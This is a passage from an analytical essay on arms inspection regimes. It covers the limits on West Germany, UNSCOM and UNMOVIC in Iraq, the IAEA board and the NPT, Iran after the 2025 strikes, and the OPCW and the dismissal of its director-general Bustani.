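The first increase came before West Germany had a navy. A group of former naval officers thought the permitted fleet too small and noticed that the treaty tied its size to the missions NATO assigned it, so they drafted a letter describing a suitable mission. In Gerhold's account, which relies on the recollections of one of them, Admiral Heinrich Gerlach, they left the letter on a desk at the supreme commander's headquarters and pretended to have forgotten it. About a month later, in July 1955, it came back with the commander's signature. His naval deputy, a French admiral, had been very helpful. By 1957 the navy had 1,980 more men than the original limit, as well as two submarines and thirteen supply ships, types of vessel the original terms had not allowed.

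Later changes followed the same route. NATO planners identified something West Germany needed, the supreme commander recommended a change, and the Council agreed. Gerhold counts eleven amendments to the production bans, six of which concerned only the navy. The Council granted every German request. It also made one change West Germany had not asked for, banning nuclear propulsion for German warships in 1968, the year the country was to launch a nuclear-powered merchant ship. Gerhold suspects that France, which had launched its first nuclear-powered vessel in 1967, may have wanted to protect its technical lead.

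Until the 1970s West German industry hardly noticed the bans, because it had enough civilian work. Then recession threatened the shipyards. Foreign navies wanted larger warships than West Germany was allowed to build, and some of the orders went to yards in neighbouring countries. The German government sounded out its partners and found that it would not win five votes with an economic argument. The supreme commander could not help either, because he could recommend changes only to meet NATO's defence needs.

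In October 1979 a member of his staff unofficially advised a German naval envoy to wait for NATO studies on arms cooperation and base the request on them. West Germany did so, arguing that it could not help reduce the alliance's costs unless it took part on equal terms. In July 1980 the Council abolished the limits on warships.

The remaining conventional bans survived partly because governments found it hard to justify the agency's payroll if its inspectors had nothing left to control. They looked for new tasks for the agency, such as studies of disarmament and European defence. Once they had begun to solve this problem, they moved quickly to end the bans. In late May 1984 the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, wrote to the supreme commander, who recommended lifting the bans on 8 June. West Germany made its formal request on 15 June, and the Council lifted the bans on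 27 June, with only the Soviet Union protesting.

The Council ended its checks on conventional stocks by January 1986. The ban on atomic, biological and chemical weapons and the agency's protocol remained. Members' withdrawals from that protocol took effect only in June 2011, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol No.IV on the Agency of Western European Union* (1954).

### The German seat and the Soviet threat

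West Germany accepted unequal limits for thirty years and, as far as the agency could tell, kept to them. Raflik credits the agency with restoring trust between France and Germany. Its seventy inspections a year may have helped, but the two countries were also pooling their coal and steel and serving in the same alliance, and nobody can separate the effects.

The seat did change how supervision felt. West German officials helped to set the rules, other members received inspectors too, and the limits began as Adenauer's own offer. Gerhold writes that the government also wanted to demonstrate compliance to build confidence, and it passed a law to carry out the 1957 convention, which France never ratified. When the shipbuilding limits began to hurt, it went to the Council instead of building ships in secret.

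The seat cannot explain why West Germany's partners were so accommodating, because Italy had no seat among the ambassadors in Rome and was still free of its limits towards the West within five years. Both countries were usually under more pressure to arm than to disarm, since the United States wanted their armies to be larger. NATO kept asking West Germany for more troops and ships, so the ceilings rose whenever they were about to constrain it.

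But a shared enemy does not explain everything either, since the German bans outlasted the Italian ones. They remained because West Germany's neighbours still feared it, because they protected some allied industries, and because until the 1970s they hardly burdened West Germany. Over such a long period, a procedure for changing the limits was valuable, and it worked mainly through NATO's staff. German officers persuaded an American general's headquarters to support the changes they wanted, and the Council then voted for them.

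Germany gained a seat on the League Council in 1926 but was still not reconciled to the Versailles terms. France did not need a stronger German army then, but in 1955 a French admiral was helping the German navy obtain submarines.

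## The United Nations commission in Iraq

Iraq, unlike West Germany, had no seat on the body that supervised it and no procedure for asking to have its limits relaxed. The UN Security Council set Iraq's terms in *Resolution 687*, adopted on 3 April 1991, about five weeks after the fighting over Kuwait stopped. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind a state without that state's consent, but it made the formal ceasefire depend on Iraq's acceptance, and Iraq accepted.

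Iraq had 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 km, and anything related to nuclear weapons. The UN Secretary-General had 45 days to plan a Special Commission (UNSCOM), which then had another 45 days to take possession of the forbidden items. But UNSCOM worked in Iraq for more than seven years, about as long as the Control Commission had spent in Germany.

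The resolution covered finished weapons as well as factories, laboratories and components, many of which had civilian uses. According to Johan Molander's chapter in Tanner's volume, Iraq could ask in writing to keep such items, but only for civilian work and under whatever checks UNSCOM imposed. UNSCOM drafted its own inspection rights because the resolution described them only broadly. Iraq resisted the draft until the Council applied pressure. From 14 May 1991 inspectors could go anywhere at any time, as in Germany in the 1920s. They could also copy documents, question staff, take samples out of the country and photograph sites from the air.

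### A chairman with a borrowed staff

UNSCOM's 21 members had little influence as a body. They met twice in 1991, for a couple of days each time. The executive chairman, Rolf Ekéus, made the decisions alone and answered only to the Security Council, so no quarrel arose over members' votes as it had over French and British votes on the Control Commission. Governments could influence UNSCOM through the Council or through the experts they lent to its office.

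The commission's office rarely had more than 25 to 30 people, and at first it had no established budget, posts or salaries. Some diplomats from non-aligned countries complained that industrialised states dominated the membership. Molander, who worked there, finds the complaint slightly disingenuous, because developing countries with relevant weapons expertise were reluctant to offer any. This fairly answers the charge of favouritism, but a commission that cannot hire its own staff must choose from the people governments are willing to send, who still have careers at home.

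The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's nuclear sites and took custody of its nuclear material, while UNSCOM dealt with the other weapons. UNSCOM alone chose which undeclared sites either body would visit. The UN Security Council confirmed this arrangement in October 1991 in Resolution 715, which also approved long-term monitoring. Because UNSCOM selected the sites, governments sent it most of their intelligence, including on nuclear work.

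The agency had experience in accounting for nuclear material but no experts in weapon design. UNSCOM borrowed such experts from the nuclear powers' laboratories. The Council addressed its requests to the agency's director general, Hans Blix, and so avoided involving the agency's board of member governments. Blix and Ekéus had both been Swedish diplomats, which Molander thinks helped them settle disputes.

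### Finding the nuclear programme

In June 1991 inspectors tried to examine trucks at a barracks in Abu Ghraib. Iraqi guards kept them out until the trucks had left. UNSCOM's office in New York then directed the team to Fallujah, where security men fired warning shots as the inspectors pursued the trucks out of the site. The trucks were carrying calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. After a stern warning and a high-level mission from the Security Council, Iraq admitted to having an enrichment programme.

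By the end of the year, UNSCOM and the agency had completed 23 inspection missions at some 120 sites. They had uncovered three methods of enriching uranium and an advanced bomb design, and overseen the destruction of 62 ballistic missiles. The air campaign had not ended the nuclear programme, partly because the coalition had not known how large it was. Inspection added something that neither the limits nor the bombing had achieved alone.

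UNSCOM depended on the threat of force to get this far. In early 1992 Iraq refused to destroy many items of equipment for making missiles. The Council declared it in serious breach of the ceasefire, and American warships moved in the Gulf. On 19 March Iraq gave way and also declared some missiles, launchers and chemical warheads that it had hidden. Molander argued that a serious breach would allow the coalition to use force again without a new vote. If so, an inspector's report could become a legal ground for war. The argument left open who could decide that a breach was serious enough.

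### Whose pictures?

To learn where to look, UNSCOM sent Iraq's first declarations to about sixty governments and asked for information. Most of what it received was satellite images and analysis of them, mainly from the major powers. The images were secret, so UNSCOM could show them to its chief inspectors and the chairman's office but could not keep them. It could not compare them with later images or request an image of a particular place on a particular day. The government that owned the satellite therefore had great influence over where inspectors went.

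To get round these restrictions, UNSCOM accepted an American offer of a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, and regular flights began in September 1991. The aircraft flew from Saudi Arabia with UN markings, and its pilot carried UN papers. UNSCOM chose the targets, could cancel any flight and owned the photographs. Iraq protested that the flights were American spying. The arrangement gave UNSCOM its own archive to study, but UNSCOM still needed the United States to supply the aircraft.

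UNSCOM set up its own unit for assessing information in February 1992. By then it had found that governments had greatly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme and sometimes exaggerated its chemical stocks. According to Molander, governments readily accepted new discoveries of weapons activity but tended to keep their old estimates when inspectors found less than expected.

Molander thought that governments exaggerated Iraq's biological programme, and he cited a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant as a site with no established link to it. Hussein Kamil, who had directed much of the concealment, defected in 1995, and Iraq then admitted that it had produced botulinum toxin at such a plant. A visit that found nothing was weak evidence while Iraq was still hiding a programme of this size.

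### Eavesdropping through the inspectors

UNSCOM's monitoring system offered the United States a different kind of access. From 1993 UNSCOM installed video cameras, eventually more than 300, at Iraqi factories and research sites. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, they began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

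Three years later, Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These signals travelled in narrow beams from hilltop to hilltop, so aircraft and satellites had difficulty picking them up. The messages had little to do with banned weapons. One UNSCOM inspector told Gellman that the commission had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

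UNSCOM's leaders did know about another operation, code-named Shake the Tree, in which commercial scanners picked up the radio traffic of the units that hid weapons from inspectors and protected Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States gave UNSCOM the intelligence relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Press reports said the material later helped the United States choose targets for air strikes. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials described the intelligence as a by-product of the inspections.

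That explanation does not fit the hidden antennas. One official told Gellman that the United States had wanted its own access to avoid depending on a multinational body whose work might stop. The United States was therefore using UNSCOM as cover for an operation designed to be independent of the commission.

Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus in 1997, had rejected the earlier allegations. "Are we spies? Absolutely not", he told the Boston Globe in January 1999, as quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. After learning of the hidden antennas, he reportedly said in private that, if the story was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers". Ekéus doubted the story, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have found anything unusual. He added that he had always opposed such spying. In 1991 he had stopped American team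 leaders from reporting directly to Washington.

Gellman relied on unnamed officials and on documents describing the operation. The American government never publicly confirmed his account of the antennas. Its spokesmen had called charges of espionage "unfathomable" a week earlier, but they now declined to repeat their denials. Gellman's sources also said that the CIA had told Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, about the operation so that the staff would not interfere. If they were right, Duelfer knew something about UNSCOM's equipment that the chairman did not. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

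The eavesdropping directly entrenched American power by giving the United States a military advantage that had nothing to do with disarmament and would have been hard to obtain without inspectors in Iraq. It also supported Iraq's long-standing complaint that the inspectors were spies, although Iraq had been hiding weapons from them well before anyone built the relays.

### The reverse veto

Lifting the sanctions was supposed to reward Iraq for disarming. Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the ban on selling goods to Iraq every sixty days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", including its compliance with all other relevant resolutions.

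Neither ban had an expiry date, so both were open to the reverse veto. Lifting either one required nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member. The United States could therefore keep the oil ban in force by itself, even if the other fourteen members agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The Council reviewed the sanctions regularly, but they continued unless it voted to end them. If they had lapsed after a year unless renewed, a single permanent member could have ended them by vetoing the renewal.

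American leaders soon said how they might use this power. On 20 May 1991, six days after the first inspection began, President George H. W. Bush said that he did not want to lift the sanctions "as long as Saddam Hussein is in power" (*The President's News Conference With Chancellor Helmut Kohl of Germany*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1991). His remarks were not entirely consistent, because he had just said that the United States would abide by the UN resolutions and would be willing to lift sanctions only if Iraq complied with every provision. But *US and UK Affirm No Easing of UN Sanctions* (1991), in the energy newsletter MEES, reported that both governments intended to keep the sanctions until Saddam Hussein was gone.

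Secretary of State Madeleine Albright (1997) was more explicit in *Policy Speech on Iraq*, where she disagreed with countries that wanted sanctions lifted once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. She said Iraq also had to prove its peaceful intentions by complying with all the resolutions, and she thought the evidence "overwhelming" that Saddam Hussein's intentions would never be peaceful. American policy could change, she added, if Iraq had a new government. She also said that sanctions, inspections and monitoring kept Iraq in a "strategic box", so in her account the inspectors were part of a policy of containment.

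Iraq's ambassador to the United Nations, Nizar Hamdoon, replied the next day in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997). He quoted paragraph 22 and accused the United States of using the Council to settle its own accounts with Iraq. He had the stronger argument on the oil ban, because paragraph 22 made its end depend only on the weapons clauses. Albright's broader test was closer to paragraph 21. Her speech did not distinguish between the two bans, even though the oil ban mattered more to Iraq, an oil exporter.

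In February 1998 Iraq and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, signed a new agreement on inspections. The United States said it would block any easing of sanctions even if Iraq kept the agreement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals*, a State Department spokesman said that Iraq also had to account for 600 missing Kuwaitis and that lifting the sanctions was "a long way off".

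These statements weakened Iraq's incentive to cooperate. A government that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does has little reason to hand over its last documents, especially if uncertainty about its weapons helps deter its neighbours. Albright's claim that early compliance would have revived Iraq's oil trade is hard to reconcile with what Bush had said in May 1991.

The American position cannot explain why Iraq began to cheat, because Iraq's declarations of April 1991 already left out most of its nuclear work and Bush did not make his statement until May. Iraq also made concessions several times afterwards, usually under threat of force. The American statements may help explain why it never tried a complete and convincing disclosure. Another reason may be that, from the end of 1996, a UN programme let Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine whether or not it satisfied the inspectors.

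Molander thought in 1992 that the sanctions would be politically difficult to maintain if a substantial minority on the Council opposed them. Arms Control Today reported that by early 1999 Russia, France and China all wanted to lift them and rely on monitoring. The United States and Britain kept the sanctions in place.

### The collapse of 1998

The February agreement covered eight presidential sites where Iraq had restricted access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, the Council endorsed the agreement in Resolution 1154 and threatened the "severest consequences" if Iraq broke its promises. The United States and Britain wanted the resolution to authorise bombing in advance. France would not accept automatic military action, so the resolution did not settle Molander's question of who could decide to use force.

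Iraq banned inspections on 5 August and monitoring on 31 October. It backed down in November, but in mid-December Butler reported that it was still obstructing his staff. President Clinton announced air strikes on the basis of that report. Butler withdrew the inspectors for their safety, and on 16 December American and British aircraft began bombing without a new Council vote. Some newspapers later wrote that Iraq had expelled the inspectors, an error that the media-watch group FAIR documented.

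The bombing was meant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections, but it ended them. Iraq then said it would not even discuss readmitting inspectors until sanctions were lifted, and UNSCOM never returned. France had made a similar mistake in 1923, when the occupation of the Ruhr stopped the inspection of the German army.

In January 1999 the Council asked a panel under the Brazilian ambassador, Celso Amorim, to review what remained of Iraq's weapons. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the panel concluded that "the bulk" of the banned programmes had gone but gaps remained in most categories, especially biological weapons. It recommended even more intrusive monitoring, by UN employees wherever possible. Fourteen of the panel's twenty members came from UNSCOM and the atomic agency, so it was not an independent check on the two bodies' record,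 but those members had little reason to play down the remaining dangers.

### UN employees

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees, paid from a small share of Iraq's oil revenue. Blix, who had left the atomic agency in 1997, became UNMOVIC's chairman. He accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them any in return.

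The Council kept the reverse veto. It offered to suspend the civilian sanctions if Iraq cooperated, but for only 120 days at a time. Each extension would need another vote, so a single permanent member could bring the sanctions back by blocking it. Russia, France and China abstained on the resolution, and Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors for almost three years.

Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors only in September 2002, when President George W. Bush was threatening an invasion. In November the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and inspections resumed on the 27th. UNMOVIC's staffing was independent of national governments, but the commission still needed American military pressure to get into the country.

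Over the next sixteen weeks UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. Its main discovery was that the Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the permitted 150 km. Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under supervision. Inspectors also found a few empty chemical warheads, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Blix later said that American and British tips had led to discoveries in only three cases, none of them involving weapons of mass destruction.

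On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the atomic agency, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forgeries. Blix said the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years. He did not say that Iraq was free of banned weapons, because the country still could not account for everything it had made.

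The American case for war drew on those gaps. In February, Secretary of State Colin Powell had reminded the Council that Iraq had declared 8,500 litres of anthrax, while UNSCOM estimated that it could have made 25,000. That estimate concerned production years earlier and did not show what Iraq still had. Inspectors thus weakened the case for war with their findings but unintentionally supplied part of it with their unfinished accounts.

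The United States, Britain and Spain wanted the Council to approve an invasion, but they could not find nine votes, and France had said it would use its veto. They withdrew their draft on 17 March. The inspectors left the next day, and the invasion began on 20 March.

### After the invasion

The United States then sent its own investigators, the Iraq Survey Group, with more than a thousand staff and no Iraqi government to obstruct them. David Kay, who had led some of the nuclear inspections in 1991, headed the group first, followed by Duelfer. Its main report, in 2004, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991, and had given up its biological programme in the mid-1990s. Saddam Hussein had wanted to escape sanctions and keep the ability to resume weapons work later, but the group found no stockpiles and no formal plan to rebuild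 the programmes.

Iraq had secretly destroyed many of the weapons in the summer of 1991 without keeping reliable records. German officials had made similar claims about weapons that disappeared before the Control Commission arrived, and inspectors could not check those either. According to Albright, Ekéus had believed it "highly likely" that Iraq still had a working force of Scud missiles. The Survey Group found no sign of one. UNSCOM's suspicions were reasonable given how often Iraq had lied, but they were wrong about the missiles.

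It is unclear how much of Iraq's disarmament was due to inspection. Iraq secretly destroyed some weapons itself, the embargo kept out replacements, and Allied bombing wrecked important biological facilities. But Iraq destroyed those weapons partly because inspectors might find them. UNSCOM also made Iraq destroy expensive factories that it wanted to keep, and years of monitoring made it risky to rebuild them. Without a commission, the United States would have had to rely on satellites and bombing, which had already missed much of the nuclear programme. On this evidence, UNSCOM helped the United States and its allies keep Iraq weak at a much lower cost than an occupation.

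### Did the inspectors restrain the United States?

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) did not constrain the United States in December 1998. After UNSCOM's chairman submitted a report critical of Iraq, the United States and Britain bombed the country without waiting for the Security Council to agree on a response.

The stronger evidence for constraint comes from 2003. The inspectors' reports gave doubtful governments a reason to withhold their votes, and the United States went to war with much less support than in 1991. Other governments had paid roughly $54 billion of the first war's $61 billion cost, whereas the United States paid for most of the second itself. This difference had other causes too, since in 1991 the coalition was reversing an obvious act of aggression. But the political scientist Alexander Thompson has argued that working through the Council reassures other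 governments about a strong state's aims, and in 2003 the United States could not offer them that reassurance.

The inspections probably did not delay the war by much. American troops were still arriving in the Gulf while Blix's teams worked, and the invasion began soon after enough troops were in place. If the inspections had effectively constrained the United States, it would have waited the months Blix had asked for.

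The political damage was greater in Britain. Prime Minister Tony Blair badly wanted a second resolution, and when he failed to get one, a cabinet minister resigned and 139 Labour members of parliament voted against him. He won the vote with Conservative support. If he had lost, British troops might have stayed out, but the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had already said publicly that the United States could go ahead without them.

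## Permanent inspectorates: nuclear and chemical weapons

Most countries that admit nuclear or chemical inspectors today do so because they joined a treaty, whereas Iraq admitted them because it had lost a war. The inspectors work for permanent bodies that have their own staff and budgets but are not backed by a victorious army. A strong state that wants an advantage has to seek it through the treaty's terms, the inspectorate's seats and votes, or pressure on its officials.

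### The nuclear bargain

Article IX of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, China just over two years before the cutoff. A country that tested later can join only by giving up its weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel have stayed out, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

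All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept *safeguards*, the accounting checks and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear material. Each state first declares its material and then keeps accounts, which inspectors compare with their own counts and measurements. Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. In 2024, according to the IAEA, inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. Iraq had built its secret programme while formally under safeguards, so the IAEA later drew up an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

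In return, the non-nuclear states keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and under Article VI every member undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. This goes further than the Versailles treaty, which held out the promise of general disarmament but committed only Germany to disarm. But Article VI sets no deadline, no limit on arsenals and no provision for inspections. A working paper on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs points out that non-nuclear states demonstrate their compliance through the IAEA, while the five nuclear-weapon states have no specific mechanism for demonstrating theirs. The United States and Russia have dismantled tens of thousands of warheads since the 1980s, but under agreements with each other or by their own decision.

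The non-nuclear states once had some leverage over disarmament. The treaty ran for 25 years, after which a majority of members could extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. With fixed periods, the non-nuclear states could have made each renewal depend on progress in disarmament. In May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. According to BASIC (2026), a British research group, diplomats framed the accompanying reforms around "permanence with accountability", which meant stronger reviews of how members kept their promises. The review conferences cannot compel anyone to disarm. A dissatisfied member can still leave with three months' notice, but a country that does not want a bomb gains little by leaving and would alarm its neighbours.

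The treaty is also very hard to amend. An amendment needs approval from a majority of members, including all five nuclear states and every other member that sits on the IAEA's board at the time. More than thirty governments can therefore each block an amendment, though only five benefit from the cut-off date.

These terms entrench the five, since inspectors help to limit the number of their nuclear rivals and the other members help to pay for the inspections. But many of the states they restrict also benefit. A country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbour has none either, and inspectors can check the neighbour. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. The treaty explains only part of the difference, because alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also kept the number down.

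### Thirty-five governors

The IAEA's Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. Under the agency's statute, each outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including uranium production, and then the most advanced state from any of eight world regions not represented among them. In practice this gives 13 designated members. The General Conference, where every member state has a vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms, and most of them cannot stand again immediately.

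India objected to this kind of arrangement before the IAEA existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history of the board's composition (Mayhew 2026), quotes India's delegate warning in 1956 that domination by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any that has been experienced hitherto". In 1957, India took one of the designated seats. When members reviewed the rules in 1969, the American delegation acknowledged that the board already had "11 de facto permanent members".

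Every governor, including those from permanent members, has one vote, and nobody has a veto. A simple majority of those voting decides most questions, but the budget needs two thirds. If all 35 governors vote, the 13 designated members need five others for a simple majority. The permanent members' advantage is that they never leave the board. According to figures Pakistan gave in 1977, countries in Africa and in the Middle East and South Asia got a turn on the board only about once every nine years. A delegation that leaves after two years has little time to master a long dispute over uranium traces, and it knows that the permanent members will still be there when its own country's affairs come up.

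In 1999 the IAEA's General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the board to 43 seats. The amendment needs acceptance by two thirds of the members to come into force, and by 2025 it had 68 of the 120 required. Since 2017 about one state a year has accepted it, and at that pace it would take more than half a century to come into force. The target also rises as new states join the IAEA.

Mayhew finds that developing countries usually pushed for a larger board and that developed countries resisted. But the amendment is a poor example of powerful states holding back weaker ones, because it would add five designated seats and only three elected ones, raising the designated share from 37 to 42 per cent. It also requires a list that assigns every member to a region, and governments have never agreed on one, partly because Arab states objected to having Israel in theirs. Many members have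 not bothered to accept the amendment.

Because no list assigns states to regional groups, some states are completely excluded from elected seats. A state cannot stand for one unless a group admits it, and no group has to admit anyone. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, tried to join a group for some thirty years. In 2025 it threatened to run against the Philippines for a Far Eastern seat, and the Far East group then admitted it. Twelve states still have no group.

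### Voluntary inspection of the five

The nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept safeguards, but all five have voluntarily accepted them at some civilian sites, as the Arms Control Association explains. They did so because other countries feared that inspection would put their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage, according to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. If American and British plants were inspected too, their companies would share the inconvenience.

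The IAEA inspects few facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states. Each state offers a list of facilities, and the IAEA chooses from it. By 1998 the American list had about 250, according to DTIRP, an American defence programme that prepares sites for treaty inspections. In 1981 the IAEA had chosen two power reactors and one fuel plant in the United States. From 1990 to 1993 it chose none there because it was short of money. For 2019, Hiroshima for Peace counts eleven facilities across all five states, with one each in Russia and the United States, both storage sites.

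The IAEA's choice is sensible because a government that may legally build bombs has no need to steal material from its own power stations. Each inspection there uses money that could pay for one in a country where diversion would matter. But this means the voluntary agreements do almost nothing to constrain the five. The IAEA's conclusion about them for 2024 was only that material in "selected facilities" had remained in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow (quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*).

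### Iran after the bombing

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The attackers must have planned the operation well before the vote. The resolution did not authorise force, but it gave them an international body's finding to cite. Neither country accepts comparable inspection, since Israel never joined the treaty and the United States is one of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises.

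Before the attack, the IAEA had estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg. Enriched further, that would be enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since, and a second war began in February 2026. Inspectors visited only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr that September. In November the IAEA reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site. As in the Ruhr in 1923 and Iraq in 1998, the use of force ended the inspections, and this time the inspectors also lost a nearly exact count of dangerous material.

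On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, according to the Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The board could easily outvote Russia and China, two of the five nuclear powers, but either can veto any penalty in the Security Council, and the newspaper thought action unlikely for that reason.

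The five permanent members of the Security Council are also the only states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. A majority on the board can accuse a country, but any of the five can veto punishment by the Council. In this case the veto frustrated the United States, but it would equally protect the United States or one of its friends.

Pressure on Iran has continued with little effect. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had accused Iran of "stonewalling". At the treaty's 2026 review conference, Iran objected to being singled out and argued that the attacks had themselves damaged the treaty, according to Inter Press Service.

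### The same rules for every member

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives no member special status. Every member must declare its chemical weapons, destroy them under inspection and open parts of its chemical industry to inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, verifies compliance. It has 193 member states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). A 41-member Executive Council, in which no member has a veto, supervises it.

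Russia and the United States had the two largest chemical arsenals. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023, more than a decade after the deadline. International inspectors thus watched the strongest military power give up a whole category of weapon, which they have never done with nuclear arms. But the convention constrained the United States mainly by removing the option of building new chemical weapons. Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, because the weapons were ageing and the armed forces had little use for them.

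The Chemical Weapons Convention's most ambitious provision is the challenge inspection, which any member can demand at any site in another member's territory. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of all its members, 31 out of 41, vote to do so within twelve hours. The accused state can cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, but it has no right to refuse the inspection.

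The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. The convention recognises neither exception. No president has had to use the power against a challenge inspection, because no member has ever requested one anywhere.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) suggests one reason: governments do not make formal challenges when the suspected state has a great-power patron. This fits Syria, which joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and had Russia's protection. Its declaration was incomplete. In August 2026, almost two years after Bashar al-Assad's government fell, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs from his time in power (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises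 Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Russia could not have blocked a challenge inspection in the Executive Council, but it could have vetoed any penalty afterwards.

Nobody has challenged states without patrons either, so patronage cannot be the whole explanation. An accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence, will look foolish if inspectors find nothing, and invites a challenge in return. Similar worries helped keep Article 213 of the Versailles treaty from being used. The threat of a challenge may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure that effect.

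The lack of a veto at the OPCW has also affected who may identify those responsible for a chemical attack. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team to do this in Syria. The team's mandate had an end date, so Russia was able to end its work in November 2017 by vetoing the renewal. The reverse veto over Iraq had the opposite effect, keeping sanctions in place. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24, with Russia against, to let the organisation's own staff identify attackers.

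Britain now wants the OPCW to use this ability in Ukraine. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, accused Russian forces of using riot control agents on the battlefield, which the convention forbids, and called for "independent OPCW identification of those responsible". Such a finding would embarrass Russia, but the Security Council would again need Russia's consent to order any penalty.

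### The removal of José Bustani

Formal equality did not protect the OPCW's first director-general. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had won a second term by acclamation in 2000, a year before his first ended. In early 2002 the United States asked Brazil to recall him, and when that failed it moved to dismiss him. American officials accused him of poor management and of taking initiatives without consulting the members. The United States paid more than a fifth of the organisation's budget, and other governments worried about its future if the Americans stopped paying.

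In March 2002 the Executive Council voted on a motion of no confidence in Bustani, which fell short of the required two-thirds majority. The United States then called a special conference of all members. On 22 April the conference voted to remove him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the motion passed with the support of only about a third of the organisation's then 145 members.

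Bustani said the real reason for his removal was Iraq. He had been trying to persuade Iraq to join the convention, which would have brought his inspectors into the country and made a war harder to justify. American officials denied this. The invasion came eleven months after his removal, which supports his account. But the United States had complaints about his management that predated the dispute over Iraq, so both could have played a part.

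He took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003, after he had been replaced and the war in Iraq had begun, the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful. It reasoned that international officials cannot be independent if member states can remove the head of an organisation at will, without proper procedure. It awarded him his lost pay and 50,000 euros in moral damages.

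The ruling left the dismissal in place but made such dismissals slightly more expensive. A director-general who remembers the case has reason to be careful with the largest contributor, even if that state never threatens anyone again, and this kind of influence does not show up in voting records.

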